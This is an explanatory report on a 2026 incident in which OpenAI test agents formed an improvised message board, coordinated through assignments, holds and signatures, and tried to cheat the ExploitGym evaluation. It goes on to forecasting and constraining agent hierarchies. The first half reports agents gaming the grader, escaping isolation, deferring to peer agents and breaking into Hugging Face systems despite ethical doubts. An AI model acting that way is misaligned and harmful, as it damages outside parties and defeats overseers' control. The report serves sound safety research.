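During an OpenAI test in July 2026, AI agents exchanged messages that included assignments, refusals and orders to stop. These messages can show whether one agent took orders from another, which Moltbook's comment data can't. OpenAI ran each agent in its own isolated environment and didn't intend the agents to communicate. The agents were trying to cheat the test and in the process broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

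The fullest account of how the agents organized is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra are on the staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three worked from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, with more detail on the models and their training.

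### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it starting July 7. Some of the tasks were impossible, which the test's developers hadn't intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

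The agents all installed software from the same internal server, where they could also leave short messages. On the evening of July 8, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, decided the task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, these were at most about 6% of them.

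PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realize that it had started the board, and thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Other agents had opened a different board about five hours earlier, but it attracted far less traffic, so being first didn't determine which board agents used most.

Most of the messages were not orders:

| Type of message | Number, July 7–13 | Share |
|---|---|---|
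| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination, such as assignments, holds and vetoes | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The coordination figure is probably too low. Wijk and colleagues sorted messages mainly by their opening words, and at least one message they describe as an assignment opens like an ordinary reply.

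The agents had learned some of this behavior in training. Of 1,196 transcripts from agents that used the board, about 90% came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May, and that training had reinforced the habit. A fresh copy of the server, installed on July 6, contained none of the old notes. Nobody assigned leaders or followers in July, but the research model had already learned to look for other agents and share work with them.

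### An agent that inherited another's notes

About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with PHASEONE10841's task found it. PHASEONE-big ("-big" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI redacted) had a much larger budget left, so it could work longer. It asked for all earlier notes and promised to share credit. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects.

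PHASEONE10841 passed on an overview of the work, which a newcomer would otherwise have had to piece together from roughly 2,000 or more messages. It had no official position to transfer, and no other agent had a say in the handover.

PHASEONE-big saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the board and decided to delegate. By about 13:00 on July 9 it had sent 31 assignments, and it went on to send hundreds. The early ones used polite phrases such as "please take" and "suggest you take".

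Wijk and colleagues estimate that PHASEONE-big sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and had dropped to about 5% by July 11. These figures are uncertain because they compare counts from two methods of classifying messages.

In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that came from PHASEONE-big, directly or through other agents. This 30% share is compatible with PHASEONE-big having made only 10% of all assignments, because an agent that receives several assignments has several chances to get one from PHASEONE-big. If each agent received three or four assignments at random, 27% to 34% of agents would get at least one from PHASEONE-big. The result therefore doesn't require long chains of command. With a sample of 30, the true share could be anywhere between about 17% and 48%.

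### Owners, recruiters and volunteers

Agents often passed parts of their assignments to other agents. In one project, agents tried to find out how OpenAI graded the test by running experiments that could make the agent running them fail its own task. Agent 49903 proposed the idea on July 9, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it without being assigned to. Interest then faded.

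PHASEONE-big revived the project by assigning it to a series of owners, the agents' term for whoever was responsible for something. It told the owners to recruit agents with little budget left. Their attempts on July 10 failed. Early on July 11 they recruited an agent called URI23816B, which got technical help from about half a dozen others and obtained one detail of the grading process. The chain from PHASEONE-big to an owner to a volunteer was two links deep, about as deep as the chains in Dochkina's larger groups.

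Agents could work on a task that another agent owned. PHASEONE-big also put an agent called US58 in charge of finding out why the agents' environments sometimes crashed and restarted. US58 made little progress, and an agent called NEWSIG later built the monitoring system that the board needed.

The coordinator's contribution is hard to judge. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, however long it ran. But by July 13 the agents had not found a general way to beat the test, and Wijk and colleagues can't tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

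Much of the work also rested on a mistaken belief. The agents could already produce the answers, but they thought a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for the method they had used. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. PHASEONE10841 had passed the belief on with its notes, and PHASEONE-big directed hundreds of agents to work on the supposed problem.

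### Holds, vetoes and a 40-second deadline

Agents that share files can easily undo one another's work. To prevent this, the agents on the board developed a few rules. "Hold" meant that others should leave something alone, "stop" meant that they should end an activity, and a veto blocked a proposal. An owner could have the sole right to change a file.

In one team of five, agent B owned a file that the others needed. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated, asking itself whether "violating single writer" was worse than having no file. It recalled that agent C had once waited for a set time and then stepped in, so it announced a countdown. No agent vetoed this, and D restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes itself.

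A veto also stopped an agent from emailing a researcher about access to a dataset. The agent first asked the board for consent, then dropped the plan after another agent, 38148c, objected that the email would be unwanted contact with someone outside the test. Because 38148c had also made the first breakthrough in the Hugging Face intrusion, the case doesn't show whether a less prominent agent's veto would have worked.

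The same rules failed when an agent posted a riskier proposal and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Nobody answered in time, so the agent proceeded. Because silence counted as consent, the agent that set the deadline could decide the outcome. Another agent put a hold on some files but found them overwritten anyway. A third noted that many others were ignoring a hold, but still followed it.

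### How mailboxes and signatures spread

Some of the board's conventions spread without a coordinator. On the evening of July 9, an agent set up the first personal mailbox, a folder for messages to one recipient, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had trouble with the huge number of entries on the main board and apparently reinvented the mailbox. It asked other agents to reply there, and by July 11 its mailbox contained 12 messages. Other agents copied the idea, and by the end of July 13 about 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes.

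Any agent could post under any name, and on the morning of July 13 one agent impersonated another by accident and triggered an unwanted action. An agent called CDA23, an important coordinator that day, then announced that it would require a cryptographic signature on future orders to proceed. Within about two and a half hours, 19 agents had published the keys that others needed to check their signatures. By the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23.

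A signature shows that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent has the right to give orders. Some agents may have confused identity with authority. One agent acted on a signed instruction without checking the signature.

### Other leaders for the later project

PHASEONE-big was not the main coordinator of the Hugging Face intrusion. A request from PHASEONE10841 started the search that led to it. After 38148c made the first breakthrough on July 11, MARB051 dropped its earlier work and set up a place on the board to organize the effort. JAN183411 became an important coordinator after making a further breakthrough that afternoon. JAN183411 and LILY assigned parts of the work to other agents.

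PHASEONE-big sent some assignments for the intrusion too. Its agents failed to find what it was looking for, and it seems to have lost interest.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the analysis for Wijk and colleagues, identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the intrusion, so no single agent led the whole board. Leadership depended on the project, and JAN183411's case suggests that an agent could become a leader by achieving something that others wanted to build on. Wijk and colleagues don't report a Gini coefficient or betweenness for the board, so nobody can yet compare its concentration with Moltbook's.

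### Pressure to give up one's own task

Recruiters looked for agents that would risk their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off by two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the answer in a forbidden way, and that the result "saves hundreds". The message ended with "please honor commit". KAM1196A was reluctant but reasoned that it should go ahead for the sake of continuity and fairness. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure whether it ran the experiment.

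The argument that KAM1196A had nothing to lose was false. It assumed that OpenAI would check the transcripts, which OpenAI didn't do, so KAM1196A could probably have passed by submitting the answer.

This pressure also affected an agent called EARLY-big, which had a large budget left and worried that ending its run would be a poor trade. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational". Another agent, 53927, volunteered for a test that could crash it permanently. Its transcript ends right afterwards, and the other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

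Agents could also refuse. Agent 49903, which had proposed the grading experiments, removed its own experiment minutes before submitting its task because it judged that the risk to its result outweighed the benefit to the others.

### Why other agents went along

The coordinators had no formal power over other agents, and the accounts describe no punishment for refusing an assignment. Differences in ability also explain little of the hierarchy, because about 90% of the agents ran on the same model. PHASEONE-big's position must have come mostly from its situation. It had the notes and the budget to follow up on them, and it arrived when many agents were duplicating work. A single case is not enough to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

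Many agents may simply have wanted to do the work anyway. Wijk and colleagues had a model tag the reasons that 100 agents expressed when they joined the Hugging Face intrusion in its busiest hour:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how OpenAI graded the test | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
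| An assignment or division of labor | 25 |
| A restart of the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons for accepting work, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the tags closely. Still, only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment, while almost all expected to learn something useful for their own task. If an agent would have chosen the work anyway, its acceptance doesn't show much about the coordinator's authority.

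The agents that risked their own tasks at another's request are stronger evidence, since they had a reason to refuse. But KAM1196A reasoned that it "should obey collective", which suggests deference to the group more than to any one leader. Other agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents free-riding on others' work. Agents rarely made explicit trades, where one did something in return for the same favor.

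Training is a likely source of this willingness. OpenAI trains its models to delegate to subagents and exchange information through an official tool, and believes the agents generalized from this to improvised channels. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate could also explain why agents treated messages from strangers as instructions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero's zone of indifference fits this explanation well, since a model that accepts most requests will follow a coordinator without giving it any special status.

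Separating these explanations would take an experiment. Researchers could send agents the same assignment under different names and with different stated budgets, then see which versions the agents follow. They could also train a similar model without the collaboration tool and check whether it accepts any assignments from strangers.

The agents also influenced each other by example. Many recognized that the intrusion was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". At least one other agent decided not to take part.

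### When the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. All eleven main coordinators of the intrusion had stopped by then or stopped soon after. Activity fell sharply, which might look as if the network failed because it lost its coordinators.

But the board lost many ordinary agents along with the coordinators. If 60% of the agents stop, the number of messages will fall by about 60% even if none of them was a coordinator. The intrusion had also produced little that helped with the test, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue, and Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. A better check would compare how much each remaining agent did before and after the loss, and whether more of them duplicated work. Wijk and colleagues report neither. They suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but don't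 know what it was.

Stopping the agents removed the network's leaders but left their written notes, and the network persisted. CDA23 coordinated work on July 13, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted signed messages from it. On July 19, agents running on another of OpenAI's internal models used material that earlier agents had left on the server. A new agent could take over unfinished work if it found written notes, as PHASEONE-big had done on July 9.

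### How reliable the reconstruction is

Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion. These covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI later gave them a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They tried to trace 100 random messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of another six. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the board's activity.

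However, the larger set still includes only agents that used the board, so it can show how participants organized but not why most agents in the test never joined. One clue from OpenAI is that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part.

The transcripts recorded when each agent started and stopped but not when it took each action, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a check against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but one was off by about nine hours. The check also drew disproportionately on parts of the transcripts with many known times. The order of events over a day is probably right, but claims about which of two agents had an idea first are less certain.

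The reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, is a bigger problem. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents doing the analysis produced over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues ran a search of the transcripts for team structures but did not have time to read much of the result. They also thought until their third visit to OpenAI that "PHASEONE" meant a phase of a project, when it was the name of the board's best-known coordinator.

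OpenAI could redact confidential information from the report, and did so in places. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it.

### A tribe, an insurgency or a security failure

The investigators had not expected this kind of organization. One of them recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) assuming that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had launched several subagents.

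The psychologist Michael Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents formed a tribe. Unlike a swarm, whose members react to their neighbors, a tribe has shared norms, prestige and institutions that preserve what earlier members learned. Morris claims that the agents developed these spontaneously and in the same steps as early humans. The comparison fits the way the agents handed over notes and the way conventions spread. But training had already reinforced collaboration through improvised channels, so "spontaneously" is too strong. Human software teams also use holds, owners and vetoes. The models had presumably read about such teams, so the agents may have borrowed these institutions instead of evolving them.

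*AI Insurgencies?* (Duarte, 2026) compares the agents with a guerrilla group and concludes that they had effective leadership but no office that would outlast whoever held it. This fits the handover on July 9, when PHASEONE-big received notes rather than a title. However, the paper's evidence is a database of 98 messages quoted in the published accounts. Investigators tend to quote striking messages, so those 98 may make the group look more organized than the other 70,000 would.

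Others see little need for such comparisons. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* describes the incident as mainly a systems problem. It criticizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote of "agent civilizations", for humanizing the agents with phrases such as "giddy with excitement". Rao, in *walter mitty effects in ai incident*, places the evidence between these two views and points out that there was too much of it for the human investigators to read. The two views partly address different questions, since weak isolation explains how the agents could reach one another but not why some of them came to assign work to the rest.

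Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, argues that the agents were obeying rather than rebelling, since everything they did served their assigned task. This describes most of the agents that joined the intrusion to get information about the grading. It fits URI23816B and the other volunteers less well, because they risked failing their own tasks to help strangers.

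## How far the structure can be predicted

The investigators of the July incident had not expected the agents to organize as they did. Whether anyone could have predicted it depends on how specific the prediction had to be. It is easier to predict that requests or authority will concentrate on a few agents than to predict how strongly. It is usually harder still to predict which type of agent will lead, such as which model or role, and hardest to predict which individual agent will.

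### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, a simple game of chance, explains much of this difference. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. If the colors stand for two equally good agents and the balls for requests, each request an agent receives makes it more likely to receive the next.

After two draws, the urn contains three red balls and one blue with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. One red and three blue is equally likely, and so is two of each. In general, after n draws, the number of red balls is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to n + 1. The red share settles in every run, because one more ball barely changes the share once the urn holds many, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the rules can therefore predict that the share will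 settle and that the leading color's share will average 75% across runs, but not which color will lead.

With more agents, the level of inequality becomes easier to predict, while the busiest agent becomes harder to predict. Suppose 100 agents start with one ball each, all in different colors. The Gini coefficient of their final shares will be between about 0.44 and 0.55 in 95% of runs. A forecaster could predict the inequality quite precisely before the start but would have only a 1% chance of naming the busiest agent.

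Types of agents are easier to forecast than individual agents because luck partly averages out within each type. If 60 of the 100 agents run on one model and 40 on another, the larger group receives more than half of the requests in about 98% of runs.

Other feedback rules give different answers:

| Rule | Red's final share | Which color leads |
|---|---|---|
| Add a ball of the color drawn | Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | A coin toss |
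| Add a ball of the other color | 50% in every run | Neither |
| Add a ball of the color drawn, with each color's chance proportional to the square of its count | 0% or 100% | A coin toss |

The second rule favors whichever color is behind, so every run ends at the same share. The mean-field model in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* also assumes a single endpoint for each type's share. Its predictions were off by about a tenth, and it can't be used to predict which individual will lead because it tracks only types. Similarly, Garicano's formula gives the number of workers a manager can support but not which agent will manage them.

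Forecasts of which individual will end up ahead improve a lot once the process has started. If 7 of the first 10 balls drawn from the original urn are red, red has an 89% chance of ending up ahead.

### Eight copies of a music market

Researchers need several histories with the same starting point to find out how much of a leader's success is luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created such histories with human participants in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They showed 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Some participants chose songs without knowing what others had chosen. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where every song started with zero downloads and participants could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

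In both of the study's experiments, downloads were more unequal, by Gini coefficient, in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Success was also less predictable. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs, judged by their popularity among independent listeners, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

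Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs from most to least downloaded instead of scattering them over a grid. List position may therefore explain part of the increase.

Someone who saw only one of these worlds could easily have concluded that its most popular song was bound to win. Someone who sees a network of agents run only once could likewise wrongly conclude that an agent that became a hub was bound to become one.

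Alisch and colleagues avoided this problem by running their world of 50 language-model agents ten times from the same start. Of 37 measures, such as how often pairs stopped talking, 32 were stable across runs. Certain pairs also formed lasting ties in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Unlike the balls in the urn, these agents had different personas, which could make some pairs more likely to form. But pairs recurred more than expected only in the main setup, which used one model and one set of personas.

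### Agreement among up to 1,000 agents

Another way to forecast a group is to measure how strongly one agent follows others. A study that did this was released as a preprint in 2024 (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*) and published in *Science Advances* in 2026. The news article *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reported on it that August.

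The agents chose between two options with meaningless names, and each group started evenly split. At each step, one randomly selected agent saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again. It had no memory, and its instructions didn't mention agreement or majorities.

De Marzo and colleagues describe the lead of the first option by m, its share of supporters minus the other option's share. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is roughly

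½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 60% of a group supports the first option, m is 0.2, and an agent with β = 2 chooses that option 69% of the time. With β = 4, it does so 83% of the time. The formula fitted nine of the ten models well, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the exception.

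A lasting majority forms if β is above 1 but not if it is below. A group of N agents becomes unanimous quickly only if β is also above about ½ ln N, which is 1.5 for 20 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β eventually falls as the group grows, so there is a size beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* gives about 1,000 as the limit for the best models, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at that size, the largest tested. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, as the time a group of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run.

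The formula predicts whether a group will agree, but not which option it will agree on. De Marzo and colleagues randomly swapped the options' names during each run to cancel out any preference for certain letters, so the winning option was random.

Flint et al. kept the agents' preferences for particular words, and the winning word became predictable in large groups. In their game, randomly matched pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word, and each agent remembered its last five rounds. In simulations based on GPT-4o's measured choices, one word of a particular pair won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A shared preference prevails in a large group, although early luck can decide the outcome in a small one. The group size at which the winner became predictable ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model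 and the words.

A single agent's first choice was a poor predictor of which option the population would settle on. Between the words "her" and "his", agents on all four models had nearly the same initial leaning, but two models' populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his". A forecast has to include how agents respond to what they remember as well as what they prefer at the start.

Neither study created a leader. A large group running on one model might choose the same coordinator every time if given two candidates, but that is an extrapolation. In Öz's article, De Marzo cautions that the agreement study shows "a basic ingredient" rather than an ability to work together on complex tasks.

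### Testing for coordination beyond the individual agents

Forecasts based on individual agents' behavior can fail if the group has patterns that no agent shows alone. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025; ICLR 2026) proposes a test for such patterns. The test uses a game in which ten agents each name a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages or see one another's guesses. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

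The game is hard for agents that all react the same way. If the total is 20 too low and each of the ten agents adds 5, the total becomes 30 too high. Some agents have to change their numbers while others keep theirs.

The test uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let V be the group's error, meaning the total minus the target, and let X₁ to X₁₀ be the agents' guesses. The score is

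I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of the ten guesses do. The score can miss coordination because it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. Riedl therefore also used other measures, and compared the results with those from data shuffled to break any coordination between agents.

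Two hundred groups of GPT-4.1 agents were tested in each of three conditions: plain instructions, instructions with a persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. Overall, the groups scored above the shuffled data, but the guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error only in the third condition. Agents in that condition also differed more consistently from one another, as they would if they had taken on roles. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target.

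The test's strong result comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on their own, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the test is unsuitable for diagnosing a single network. Riedl's method also measures coordination after it has happened and doesn't identify a leader. It could still show a forecaster where measuring individual agents is probably not enough. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should use tests of this kind before claiming that a group is more than the sum of its parts.

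### Predicting a group from one agent's responses

The most successful forecasts so far are of what spreads through an existing network. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent ran on a small Mistral model and was given the number of accounts it followed and how many of them had shared the post. Before making predictions, the researchers asked individual agents the same question 200 times for each combination of these two numbers.

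Predicting whether an agent would share a post required knowing how many contacts it had, as well as the proportion of them who had shared it. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post did the same at most 1% of the time. One that saw 20 of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A forecast based only on the proportion would give both agents the same chance of sharing, and its errors were larger in networks with hubs, where the number of contacts varies most. Forecasts that included the number of contacts closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network.

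Baumann and Starnini point out that this success is expected. Their agents had no memory and could respond only to the post and the two numbers, all of which the researchers had measured. Agents that remember earlier exchanges or choose their own contacts would require many more measurements.

Small errors also add up. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports a model that predicted agents' next states with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a scale where guessing gets about 50%. Accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% when the model predicted whole runs from their starting point. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) found that better predictions of individual opinions don't always improve forecasts of the group as much.

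### What defeats a forecast

A forecast based on older models can fail for newer ones. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated De Marzo and colleagues' measurement with newer models and found that the majority force (β) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 did not weaken in larger groups. DeepSeek's stayed at about 1.9. Itkin concludes that these models have no limit on group size, but the criterion is only that β stay above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority but not for quick unanimity. Under De Marzo and colleagues' stricter condition, a β of 1.9 would limit DeepSeek to groups of about 45 agents.

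Small changes to a prompt can matter just as much. GPT-4o's majority force fell as the group grew when the model read a long list of opinions. The decline disappeared when Itkin added one sentence giving the number of supporters on each side. An interface that shows totals instead of a list could therefore remove a limit found in earlier tests.

Agents may also respond to the forecast itself. If a registry publishes a forecast that a certain supplier will be the busiest, some agents may choose that supplier because it seems popular, which makes the forecast come true, while others may avoid it because they expect a queue, which makes the forecast fail. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a later study of the music market, found that distorted information about popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its success. A forecaster who publishes a prediction should therefore test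 it both on agents that can read it and on agents that can't.

The hardest problem may be channels that the observer doesn't know about. Before the July test, a map of the intended links between OpenAI's agents would have been empty, and a forecast based on it would have ruled out any hierarchy. The mix of known channels also affects the structure. When Alisch and colleagues restricted their agents to a public feed, without private messages or group workspaces, the agents formed more lasting pairwise ties and larger cliques.

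### Forecasting a network before it runs

A useful test would require researchers to commit to a forecast of an unseen network before its agents start. Itkin registered five predictions about how a simplified model's errors would change with population size. All five held for one type of decision, but two failed for another. Registering the predictions made it harder to adjust the theory afterwards and report only successes. Neither these predictions nor Baumann and Starnini's were about hubs or leaders.

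A forecast for a self-assembling network could give a range for the Gini coefficient of requests, each model's expected share of requests, and each agent's probability of becoming the busiest. To cover authority, it would also have to predict whose instructions the other agents will follow when two agents disagree. Researchers would then run the same network many times, and repeat both the forecast and the runs with a new model, a reworded prompt and an additional channel.

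The forecast should be more accurate than simple alternatives. For agent types, one alternative is to assume that each type gets requests in proportion to its number of agents. For individual agents, it is to assume that all are equally likely to lead. A second forecast, made after the first hour, should be more accurate than picking whichever agent is ahead at that point.

Even ten runs could show whether individual leaders are predictable. If 50 agents were equally likely to lead each run, the chance that some agent would lead three or more of the ten would be only about 4%.

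## Ways to constrain the structure and what they cost

A rule that applies to every agent doesn't require a forecast of which agent will lead. If an operator limits how many requests any agent may take, for example, the limit covers the hub too, whichever agent that turns out to be. Agent platforms already enforce a few rules of this kind, and researchers have proposed many more. There is little evidence on how they change a network's structure:

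| Constraint | Concentration it limits | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated lists of candidates | Requests | Tested on tools | Loses useful rankings |
| A minimum chance for newcomers | Requests | Untested on agents | Some work goes to weaker agents |
| Caps on load or spending | Requests, control of money | Partly in use, effect untested | The ablest agent turns work away |
| Caps on further delegation | Size and depth of a hierarchy | In use, effect untested | More direct subordinates per coordinator |
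| Permissions that shrink | Authority | Partly in use, effect untested | Delays |
| A right to leave | Lasting authority | Tested in simulations | Smaller groups save less |
| Short terms | Lasting authority | Theory only | Frequent handovers |
| Identities and records | Authority that nobody answers for | Partly in use, effect untested | Less privacy, hurdles for newcomers |
| Alarms and human review | Whatever the alarm measures | Proposed | False alarms |

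### Which candidates an agent sees

A registry affects which agents a client can find and the order in which they are listed. Rotating the order prevents the same agent from always being listed first. In Blankenstein and colleagues' tests, this corrected for list position, but the models still chose certain tools more often than others. Rotation alone would therefore not remove a hub that became one because of its well-worded description.

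A registry could also guarantee newcomers some work. Suppose it sends a portion ε of requests to agents picked at random, and the rest in proportion to the requests each agent has already received. Every agent's expected share then drifts slowly towards an equal share. The gap is proportional to t^(−ε), where t is the total number of requests so far, so to halve it the total must grow about a thousandfold if ε = 0.1 and fourfold if ε = 0.5.

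Guaranteeing every agent a small chance of being chosen won't break up an established hub, but it can reveal how good the newcomers are. With 100 agents, 1,000 requests a day and 10% of requests assigned at random (ε = 0.1), each agent gets about one random request a day. After a month, the registry can usually tell an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time, and it could start ranking agents by results. If the hub succeeds 90% of the time and the average agent 70%, random assignment causes about two extra failures per 100 requests. That seems acceptable for translations, but not for payments that nobody can reverse.

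Spreading work more evenly among agents can also do harm. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy reduced a favored role's advantage, answers improved only where the favored agents weren't the most capable. Sending each task to the less busy of two candidates, as Gölz and colleagues propose for votes, also ignores skill.

Guaranteeing every agent a chance at work also rewards owners who register many agents. An owner who adds 100 copies to a list of 100 agents collects half of the randomly assigned requests. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents lock up a small bond with each bid for work, such as $0.50 on a $5 bid. A hundred fake bids would then tie up $50, which wouldn't stop a rich owner, but the bond requirement might stop an honest newcomer with little money.

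### Caps on load and spending

A cap on requests limits a hub directly, but it may keep clients away from the agent that does the work best. Suppose the best agent gets 90% of answers right and the others get 70%. If the best agent handles all of a day's 100 requests, 90 answers are right. If a cap limits it to 40 and the others handle the remaining 60, 78 are right (36 + 42).

On a day when the most capable agent is down and no other agent can take over its work in time, the network gives 90 fewer right answers without the cap and 36 fewer with it. Even so, the cap improves the average only if that agent is down on more than 22% of days (12/54), and few services are that unreliable. The justification for a cap therefore has to be protection against rarer and worse events, such as a hub that misuses its position or gives everyone the same wrong answer.

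A cap does little against a shared mistake if the work moves to other agents running on the same model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends diversifying the agents and their underlying models as a remedy for such correlated failures.

AP2, a payment protocol for agents, lets a person sign a mandate that authorizes an agent to spend up to a set amount. This limits how much that person can lose, but not how much money one purchasing agent can control if 50 people each give it a mandate. Limiting that would require a cap on the agent's total across all mandates.

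In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, agents with little reputation face caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, while high-reputation agents work with minimal intervention. This protects clients from unknown agents, but it could also entrench hubs, because an agent with more freedom can take on more work and gain more reputation. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks.

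*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) proposes giving every user the same starting amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The paper acknowledges that more capable agents may still bid better. Anthropic's Project Deal suggests that ability can matter a lot. In this week-long marketplace in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports that people with the stronger of two models earned more as sellers and paid less as buyers. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one.

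### How far agents may pass work on

The number of agents in a hierarchy grows very quickly with its depth. If each agent may start five others, the numbers are:

| Levels below the first agent | Agents on the lowest level | All descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 30 |
| 3 | 125 | 155 |
| 4 | 625 | 780 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,905 |

If each agent can have up to five children, cutting the depth limit from four levels to two reduces the maximum number of descendants from 780 to 30. With b children per agent and d levels, the maximum is b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1).

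The last row matches the default limits in OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, which are five levels and five active children per agent. An operator can raise the limit on children to 20, which would in theory allow about 3.4 million descendants. Limits on how many agents can run at once, and the cost of running them, would stop almost any operator long before that. OpenClaw withholds the tools for starting further agents at the lowest permitted level, so the depth limit doesn't depend on agents following instructions.

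Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is much stricter by default. It allows one level of agents below the first and six open agent threads at a time, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Such limits matter more when agents can delegate without a request from the user. ChatGPT can do this at a setting called Ultra, while at other settings users have to ask for it. Codex has a similar mode, and *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) reports that the limits on depth and threads still apply there.

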